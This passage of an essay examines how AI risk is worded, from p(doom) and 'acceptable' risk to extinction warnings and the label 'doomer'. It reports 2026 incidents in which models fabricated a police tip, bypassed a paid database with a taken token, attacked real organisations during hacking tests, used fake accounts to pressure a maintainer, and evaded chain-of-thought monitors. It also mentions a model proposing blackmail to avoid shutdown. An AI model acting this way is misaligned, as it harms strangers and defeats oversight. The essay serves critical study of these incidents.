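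With the population of 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton could work from measured properties of nitrogen nuclei, but there is nothing similar to measure for a future AI. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. "Constant" is therefore a strange word for the chance of losing control of AI. A constant in physics has one value for everybody, but this chance depends on how carefully people build AI, and personal estimates run from almost zero to more than 90 percent. The term names p(doom) after a physicist, though it defines the event more narrowly.

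Compton's threshold was exact, but Khlaaf and Myers West think no expert should make that kind of decision. If the story is right, a physicist decided in secret what chance of burning the whole world was low enough, and two billion people were exposed to the risk without knowing about it. A written number makes a decision easier to check only if other people can see it.

### Acceptable to whom

A sentence can call a risk "acceptable" without saying who accepts it. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends whether the safeguards suffice, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. "We keep residual risk at levels acceptable to our leadership" would therefore be accurate, but it would lead readers to ask why anyone else should accept that risk.

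Anthropic partly concedes this. It warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it intends to have outsiders review its reports. An outside reviewer can catch bad reasoning, but has no more authority than the company to accept a risk on behalf of strangers.

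People near an American reactor at least get electricity from it and can vote for the Congress that oversees the NRC. A farmer in Nigeria would die in the same AI catastrophe as everyone in San Francisco, but can't vote in California and may have no use for the model. Nobody has asked the farmer whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's test of whether benefits to the world exceed costs counts the farmer as one of eight billion people, so the benefits can exceed the costs even if the farmer gains nothing.

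Even a public and explicit number protects only the people who are counted. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an algorithm that the Israeli military used to predict how many civilians an attack in Gaza might affect. It estimated the number of people in an area from the phones connected to nearby cell towers, so it missed people whose phone batteries were dead and children too young to have a phone.

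## How AI companies describe what their models did

In the summer and fall of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models had deceived, broken into or tried to break into real organizations during tests. None of these episodes came near the companies' thresholds for severe harm. The companies, the testers, journalists and one of the affected organizations all published accounts, so readers can compare the wording with what happened. They can't do this for "takeoff" or "pivotal act", because no such event has happened.

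### A tip about a murder

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

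Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies this episode as Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". That description leaves out that the form was a tip about a murder and that Claude had made up what it wrote. Anthropic was not concealing what happened, since it gives the text of the tip elsewhere in the report. It does not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

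The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release, and they called the submission a "false homicide tip", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. In Anthropic's category, Claude is the one who acts, but the police addressed their demand to the companies, which decide whether to let a model act on strangers' websites.

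The word "unintended" in Anthropic's title leaves unclear who did not intend the actions. Anthropic certainly did not intend the tip. Whether a model can intend anything is a harder question, but people usually call their own accidents "unintended", so readers may think the report has answered it.

Anthropic also says that the cases it describes had "minimal real-world impact". This is a fair description of the result, but the impact was minimal because the police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. It does not show that the model's action was safe. Bot Mutiny reports that the police saw no sign of a breach but said that this did not diminish the seriousness of an AI presenting fabricated information as though a witness had sent it.

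The police used the word "unacceptable" only for the delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and by most accounts told the police nine days later, so most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* instead applied the word to the model's "rogue behavior". The headline criticizes the model more harshly than the police did and leaves out their criticism of the company.

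Anthropic calls most of the behaviors in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, the model searched a state agency's paid database without paying, using an access token it had taken from the agency's public dashboard. The term is useful to engineers because it groups actions that may have a common cause and that training might reduce. But persistence is normally a virtue, and the word describes the episode from the point of view of someone who wanted the task done, so the agency would probably use a different one. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so readers cannot check the total described as "minimal".

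### Break-ins during security tests

To test how well a model can hack, developers give it a practice target, usually a simulated network containing a secret piece of data. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, the practice environment was connected to the real internet, although the model had been told it was not. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

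In its September assessment, Anthropic uses the active voice for what the models did (they upload, attack and break in) and the passive voice for what people did. Claude "was told" that it had no internet access and, "due to a misconfiguration", it "was mistakenly connected". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) said more about who was involved, attributing the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic had reason not to assign blame while an outside inquiry was under way, and it acknowledges that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Even so, its sentences present only the software as acting.

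Headlines about other companies also made the model the grammatical subject. CNN's in August was "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", and The Indian Express wrote in September that Gemini, Google's model, had "hacked three companies" in a "breakout". "Hacked" is an accurate word for getting into a computer system without permission, and it takes an object, so both headlines had to mention who was hacked. Bot Mutiny states more exactly that Gemini guessed the credentials for three companies' websites. "Breakout" is more doubtful as a general name for such events, because it implies that something was holding the model in, which was not the case in Anthropic's incidents.

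The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left the internet connection on when it ran similar exercises in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI (2026) later detailed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted but still called this "a serious incident".

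"Unsanctioned" makes an attack sound like a breach of procedure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines the word as going "beyond the intended scope of the evaluation", which judges the act by the rules of the test rather than by what it did to the maintainer. Few people outside a testing laboratory would think to ask whether an attack was sanctioned, but the testers need such a word because they had asked for an attack on a practice target and have to distinguish it from the attack they got. This explains the odd title of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

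The news article *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) uses the word "unsanctioned" in its headline, but its summary says that the models "attacked" real people and organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) makes the models sound as if they enjoyed themselves. Anthropic itself used stronger language than either article, calling the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty".

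| Account | Who acts | Who is on the receiving end | How it rates the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the murder tip | Claude | An unnamed organization | "Minimal real-world impact" |
| Philadelphia police | An AI model, and the companies that must control it | Victims, families and investigators | Serious, though without a breach |
| Anthropic on its own security tests | Claude | "Third parties", including a real company | "Serious", though "within a narrow scope" |
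| CNN and The Indian Express (headlines) | The model | Other companies | No rating |
| AISI on its test | The models | Real people, including a software maintainer | "Serious", though without harm |
| Anthropic on AISI's test | Claude Mythos 5 | "Real people and organizations" | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

Anthropic used its mildest words for the cases it considered least severe, as an honest writer would too, so the table does not simply show that the company is mild and everyone else is blunt. The wording becomes a problem where it omits facts a reader would need to disagree with the rating.

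### The case for waiting

When testers first report an incident, they seldom know why the model acted as it did. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, said it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. Writing that the model had lied to them would have meant claiming to know this. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody gave permission, which AISI could establish at once. Coroners likewise write "unexplained death" when they do not yet know the cause, and this is not considered a cover-up.

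Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, in July, was not neutral. It described them as "closer to operational failures" and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting.

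By September, Anthropic had tested this explanation on Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make the surroundings look more clearly real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior did not change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributed the conduct to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said.

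This correction supports neutral wording. "Claude attacked because it thought the target was fake" is as much a claim about motive as "Claude lied", though a more forgiving one. Anthropic also wrote that "Claude gained unauthorized access", and that statement needed no correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written about the September assessment, still uses the forgiving version, explaining that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". This wording faults neither the people nor the model.

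Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested new automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitors resemble Cohn's strategists only in part, since they have no conscience to dull, but they too relied on a description of an attack that left out its victims.

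*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated replays, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, which lets them say that something went wrong before they know what, if anything, the model believed.

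A company can be cautious about motive and still state the act. It could write "Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real murder, and we do not know why" without prejudging the motive, because "false" describes the tip and not the state of mind behind it. The case for waiting justifies "unsanctioned" in AISI's first report, but it does not explain "sensitive form", which appeared after Anthropic had completed its technical review of the tip. Experiments on euphemism suggest that a company risks little by using such a phrase, because readers will seldom think worse of it for doing so.

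### Words that make a machine sound human

"Recklessness" and "dishonesty" are hardly euphemisms, but they invite a different objection. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, argues that AI researchers and companies exaggerate what machines do by describing it in words for human minds. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from two of them at once and can disown either. The paper compares this with insinuation. When George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott decision as a Supreme Court error, he hinted, without committing himself, that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned.

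Some writers call it "glosslighting" when someone gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the definition if challenged. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things, but a language model that cites a nonexistent book has no senses and has only produced likely text. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" leaves open whether such models are "actually 'reasoning'", despite its title. These writers argue that nobody has to intend the confusion, and that it is enough that people could foresee it and that institutions reward it.

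Anthropic defines "recklessness" as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. In everyday speech, a reckless person knows the danger and goes ahead anyway. A company could let the public assume the everyday meaning, which makes its product sound formidable and shifts the blame onto it, and then tell a court that it meant only a statistical tendency. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and critics underrate how useful its definition is for experiments. Researchers can change the evidence of danger and measure whether the model stops, as Anthropic did. "The system generated a likely sequence of commands" avoids suggesting a mind, but it is equally true of a model that attacks a company and one that suggests a recipe.

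One word can both make a model sound human and sanitize what it did. "Persistence" credits software with a human character trait and also makes getting around a restriction sound admirable. "Hallucination" implies an inner life and also makes a false statement sound like a symptom, for which nobody is to blame. Technical replacements would avoid implying human traits but could still sanitize, as "collateral damage" does when it refers to the killing of civilians.

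### Responsibility without accountability

Incident reports are a small part of what AI companies publish about safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety-related documents from three major companies that make general-purpose chatbots. It used critical discourse analysis, in which researchers interpret how the wording of a text gives some people authority and leaves others out. It found that the documents distribute responsibility widely, among companies, users and governments, while accountability remains unclear. Responsibility here means having a job to do, and accountability means having to answer to somebody when it goes badly. A company can write at length about everyone's part in safety without saying what it would owe a person its model harmed.

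De and her colleagues also found that the documents present risk as broad and urgent, and offer continuous monitoring, adversarial testing and gradual release as the response. Internal committees govern, and the companies call for regulation selectively. They conclude that this makes the companies look like proactive stewards while limiting outside oversight.

The researchers' conclusions depend on interpretation, so another team might read the same passages more charitably. Three companies are too few to represent the industry, and a collection without airlines or drug makers cannot show whether AI companies write differently from other firms. The researchers also define safety broadly enough to include equitable access and inclusion, so a document about keeping a model from attacking strangers' computers will nearly always fall short of their standard, however good it is.

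The study appeared in April, before the summer's disclosures, which only partly fit its findings. Anthropic did more than distribute responsibility. It admitted that its testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, notified the affected parties, and gave the evaluation organization METR wide access to transcripts and staff. However, METR's investigation depended on Anthropic's agreement, which initially covered eight weeks. Conrad Stosz, formerly head of the US government's center for AI standards, welcomed the company's October disclosures but told TechCrunch that they underscored the need for independent verification.

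Nathan Matias, a researcher who campaigns for such independent evaluation, sees a nuclear precedent for the dispute over words. Matias's *Strange Stability* draws on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about scientists who publicly advised the American government on arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Wilson recounts that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin sent *Scientific American* a draft that supported a weapon, but the published article opposed the weapon. The two became models of the independent scientist while taking contracts from the arms industry. Matias concludes from the book that "stability" could mean whatever an expert needed at the time, and suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now be such words.

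Cohn objected to "stability" because it took the place of peace. Matias objects that insiders who control a word's definition can use it to steer policy. He presents this as a lesson he is pondering and does not analyze how companies use the two words. He also concedes that his argument for independent evaluators is partly an argument for paying them.

AISI's use of "alignment" is some evidence against him. AISI defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 failed by this definition, which would not have been possible if the word could mean anything. But the definition judges a model by the intentions of the people who direct it, so a stranger's interests count only if those people thought of them. Nobody at Anthropic intended a false murder tip, and nobody had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to leave forms alone.

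## Warnings that name extinction outright

Some of the people who fear AI most have long complained that their own field's terms are too mild. They have come up with a name, a public statement and a book title containing the words "everyone dies", all blunter than anything Cohn heard from the strategists. Most critics of this language find it too lurid rather than too clean.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

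People who feared extinction first called their work "AI safety". According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay by a critic of the movement, other groups then adopted the name for smaller concerns such as misinformation and biased chatbots. The people worried about extinction switched to "AI alignment", but other groups adopted that name too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which states the concern about extinction directly. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a copy of the Wiktionary entry, dates the word to 2023. MIRI (2023) was using it by March of that year, with "alignment" in parentheses for readers who didn't know the new term.

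AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* explains that people use the word facetiously because they feel the other terms tend to drift toward smaller risks. Its example comes from a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman as calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity", then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman's words were already plain, and Blumenthal still took them to be about unemployment after reading them aloud, so a blunter name for the field might not have helped him.

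Christiano disputed this history in the comment *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, pointing out that "alignment" had never meant only keeping people alive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used it for matching an AI's aims to human values, and MIRI's first definition was about reliably pursuing beneficial goals. Yudkowsky later broadened it to cover all research relevant to getting good results from advanced AI, which Christiano called "an absolutely terrible definition" because practically anything might count. If he is right, the people who complained that the word had been stolen were mistaken and had defined it badly themselves. He still had some sympathy for the new name, though he usually says "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us".

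The older names have also become more or less respectable over time. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

"Notkilleveryoneism" never caught on widely, and it misstates what many potential users believe. One forum commenter advised people not to talk about AI killing "literally everyone" unless they are confident that a misaligned AI would do so. Someone like Sam, who thinks AI is nine times as likely to take permanent control as to kill everyone, would be naming his work after the outcome he thinks is less likely. Even this word's meaning has started to broaden, as Wiktionary defines it as preventing "harms such as literal human extinction", which makes extinction one example of the harms.

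### One sentence for everybody to sign

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst outcomes, and they hoped a short text would make this easier and show how many experts were worried. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts that the Future of Life Institute had published a longer letter two months earlier, calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Signing that letter meant endorsing the pause as well as expressing concern.

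The 2023 statement names the outcome plainly but doesn't specify who is building the AI or what anyone should do, although several of the builders signed it. It combines "extinction", a biological term for the end of a species, with generic policy language such as "mitigating" and "societal-scale risks". If the companies' chief executives had signed the sentence "We may be building something that kills everyone, and governments should help prevent this", readers would have asked why they didn't stop. The omissions allowed academics and executives to sign the same text, but they also let the executives warn of the danger as though their own companies weren't contributing to it.

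### If anyone builds it

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, refers to both the people who build the AI and the people who die. "Anyone" is a reply to governments that think the danger depends on which country wins the race. The title is also conditional, so it avoids one of the ambiguities of p(doom) by making no claim about whether anybody will build a superhuman AI.

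The book's argument starts with how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in tests, which selects for what it does and not for what it wants. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans who know this still use contraception. A superintelligence could likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted and not care. It would pursue whatever odd aims its training had left it with. People would be in its way because they might switch it off or build a rival, and because it could use the energy and materials they need to live. Since it would be far more capable than they are, it would win. The claim applies to a superintelligence built with something like present methods and understanding, a condition the title omits.

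In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) explains why he and Yudkowsky had not softened their language. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they dared to say was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

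Soares thinks timid wording does harm, because listeners judge a danger partly by how much the speaker asks for. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares writes that asking for annual reports would look "fishy" if the bill's supporters really believed that everyone was going to die. A friend who had helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

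His other evidence is the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The group is small, and people who dislike a book are more likely to say they have no time than to write a hostile blurb. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. One commenter agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, but said they need not adopt the claim in the book's title, which the commenter did not believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would find "everyone dies" as inaccurate as a euphemism, because it overstates the risk.

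### Whether extinction is good for business

In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies defend themselves differently, by drawing attention to enormous future dangers. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He points out that in early 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds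 later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

These events fit Kayser-Bril's theory but are weak evidence of a strategy. He doesn't claim to know of any agreement among the companies, and thinks their chief executives more likely saw the power of the story and pushed ahead. The fear is also much older than the companies, since Good wrote about it in 1959. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

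Parts of the industry now spend money to discredit these warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse the people who give such warnings of impeding American progress. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. Companies would be unlikely to attack these warnings if they relied on them as their best defense. But Anthropic, the rival that the committees say regulation would favor, does warn of existential threats. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but told the Inquirer that many advocates risk being "too cozy" with the companies.

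A warning can also help the industry unintentionally. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that warnings about superintelligence convinced entrepreneurs that it was achievable and supremely powerful, inspiring them to found OpenAI and its competitors. It predicts that a government convinced of the same thing will develop AI for its armed forces rather than stop it. Milder language would not solve this problem, because entrepreneurs and generals are attracted by the claim that superintelligence would be powerful.

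### What the warnings assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the reasoning behind the warnings. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, and analyzed the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. Many of these papers defined uncontrollable AI by consciousness, self-awareness or similar states, often without showing how a machine would acquire them. Calculations of the timing and probability of disaster were very common. Almost no paper discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, investment and the companies that own it. The researchers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible dangers that deserve priority, and they call for "a de-escalation of rhetoric".

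To Bareis and colleagues, words such as "apocalyptic" seem designed to grab attention, while the calculations make speculation look more objective than it is. Their complaint about the calculations is close to Cohn's complaint about models, but Cohn was concerned that the dead had been left out. Bareis and colleagues are concerned about the owners, since a paper that treats AI as an agent acting alone leaves out whoever built it and paid for it.

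Their review applies only partly to the warnings most people hear. It excluded books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place, and the search predates *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument requires a machine to pursue its aims effectively but not to be conscious. The paper is also unreliable on politics. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen and his ties to JD Vance with helping bring existential risk into American policymaking, although Andreessen has publicly ridiculed such fears and Vance has dismissed concern about AI safety.

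### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as one of several attempts to push the subject aside. The editorial raised a testable question about whether people who hear about extinction pay less attention to the harm AI already does.

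*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, who came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. Hoes had no obvious wish to help the people who give these warnings, and called their subject "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious".

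The experiments are good evidence about individuals but not about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, so it may have to choose between risks that a newspaper reader can worry about at the same time. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarized policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Swoboda and colleagues, however, note that AI companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms, because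 these harms can damage their brands.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured how an audience reacted to the blunter message. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group. Even at an event about this book, the question combined extinction with disempowerment, as Grace's surveys did.

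The two studies show that warnings can raise concern, but not that the word "extinction" is responsible, because neither described the same danger bluntly to some people and mildly to others.

### "Doomer"

The people who give these warnings have not agreed on a name for themselves, so their opponents call them "doomers". Many of them find the word somewhat offensive, though some use it for lack of a better one. Its meaning is as unclear as that of "doom". One forum writer had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but the people they asked at a party understood it differently. In internet slang, a doomer is also someone who has given up hope, which poorly describes people who lobby governments and draft treaties.

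The forum writer objects mainly that the label turns a belief into an identity, so a "doomer" who abandons the belief when the evidence changes also leaves a tribe. The writer prefers "AI pessimist", or stating what the person believes. A critic of the movement replied elsewhere that the movement keeps discarding its own names, so outsiders have to choose between being inaccurate and being rude, and he would rather be rude. That is a fair answer for someone who needs a short word, but it does not make "doomer" more precise.

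The vagueness of the word "doomer" makes it useful in politics. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Frightening language may well influence a violent person, and that is a real danger of speaking bluntly. But blaming "doomers" extends the blame to everyone who holds a belief, and the label is so loosely defined that it could include Altman himself, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

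### Everyone, and nobody in particular

The strategists Cohn studied could speak only as users of the weapons. The blunt warnings about AI do better, because "everyone" includes the speaker and the listener, and the losses are counted in human lives. Soares suggests this example of plain speech: "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." The first three words are jargon, but the rest is addressed to a possible victim and concerns his own death. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded a research group, has found that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to people outside the field. In bars and airports he now tries "I think we might all die", and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, people ask him to go on.

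However, "everyone" is also a total, and feelings do not reliably grow with totals. Yudkowsky named a billion deaths and still wrote that he would "take" a large chance of them. Cohn doubted that vivid words could fix an abstract scheme, and her doubt applies to his book too, because its conclusion rests on general claims about what training produces and what a superintelligence would do. A vivid title does not make those claims true, and if they are true, a milder title would not have made anyone safer. Unlike the strategists' model of limited war, which made a catastrophe look manageable, the book predicts that nobody survives.

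An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that art can help people imagine a catastrophe in a way that argument can't. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a naval officer in Melbourne knows that fallout from a nuclear war will kill him, his wife and their baby within months. He spends an afternoon looking for bicycle wheels for a trailer, while his wife plans a garden. Readers remember the garden, though hardly anyone can imagine several hundred million deaths from radiation. The essayist thinks that no one has yet made such a work about AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about extinction, but its main character is the AI.

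The essayist wants people to fear something specific, such as a safety review that a particular company skipped, rather than simply to be more afraid. An obvious objection is that flying became extremely safe without any great novel about plane crashes, after airlines let crews report mistakes without punishment. The essayist replies that engineers can fix a mechanical fault among themselves, but that only outside pressure will restrain a few very powerful companies. This seems right, though the essayist also concedes that nuclear fiction and testimony may have taken twenty or thirty years to affect policy.

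Making a danger concrete can also distort it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then found another detail deep in the research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video got 10 million views, although the experiment was a simulation and nobody had died.

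## Gender, expertise and who is heard

Cohn also made a feminist argument about whom the strategists took seriously. Her point about euphemism doesn't depend on it, and would stand even if every strategist she met had been a woman. The feminist argument needs a separate test, because people who discuss AI risk could share the strategists' mild words without sharing their ideas about men and women.

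### "Like a woman"

*Wars, Wimps, and Women* (Cohn, 1993) opens with a physicist who was discussing nuclear war with colleagues when he realized they were talking about "only" 30 million deaths. He said so, and the others shamed him. He said afterwards that he had felt "like a woman".

The word "only" is partly defensible, since a planner should prefer a strategy that kills 30 million people to one that kills 60 million, and has to compare the two to say so. But the physicist had reminded the room that the number was a count of people killed, without disputing it, and his colleagues treated this as an embarrassment. Cohn had a similar experience in a war game, which the chemist Cheryl Rofer recounts in *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*. Cohn's team refused to use its nuclear weapons, someone called her a wimp, and she felt that her political and moral reasoning had "just disappeared".

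She explains both episodes by a habit of sorting qualities into masculine and feminine ones. Dispassion, objectivity and courage count as masculine, while empathy, caution and vulnerability count as feminine and inferior. Someone who pictures the victims of a war therefore seems to be thinking badly, when Cohn considers this part of thinking well. In a 2019 essay for the Ploughshares Fund, Cohn argues that "realistic" does the same work as "wimp" in more polite company. Her example is Nikki Haley, then US ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2017 that "as a mom" she wanted a world with no nuclear weapons, but that "we have to be realistic". Haley attributed the wish to her family feelings and then set it aside as a basis for policy. (She may also have had good reasons to think a ban would fail, which the word "realistic" neither states nor rules out.)

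As the example suggests, Cohn's subject is ideas about gender, which women can hold too. She doesn't think masculinity is enough to explain how men think about war, and she found many explanations that had little to do with gender. She also doesn't assume that women would choose gentler policies. *Might Feminism Revive Arms Control*, a research paper from Vienna, gives a reason for this caution, citing a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which American women supported a nuclear strike on Iran at least as much as men did.

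Global Security Review objects that Cohn offers no alternative theory of deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from her work that deterrence fails. But strategists could be right about deterrence and still have no good reason to shame the physicist.

Her argument combines three claims: that the strategists' imagery is sexual, that they disqualify people who show emotion, and that their language silences outsiders. Each could be true of the discussion of AI risk without the others.

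### Sexual imagery

The sexual imagery in nuclear language is obvious. In *The Language of Nuclear Weapons*, Francis lists "deep penetration", "erector launchers" and talk of putting missiles in "the nicest hole". One security specialist complained that under President Carter the United States was "spreading its legs for the Soviet Union". Another expert dismissed West German politicians who worried about public opposition to new missiles as "limp-dicked wimps".

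Some of these terms are also literal. An erector launcher raises a missile upright, and engineers need a word for a warhead that goes through concrete. The remarks about Carter and the West Germans served no technical purpose, and they are better evidence for Cohn because the speakers were judging a policy by how manly it seemed.

The vocabulary of AI risk has no clear counterpart. "P(doom)" comes from probability theory, "takeoff" from aviation and "FOOM" from comic books, while other images involve monsters, card games and paper clips. None of these resembles the remark about Carter. A missile's shape invites the comparison, and a language model has no shape. Cohn also heard much of her material in conversation during a year among the strategists. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI safety researchers, so their private talk could differ from their published language. On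 the published evidence, though, this part of her critique does not apply to AI risk.

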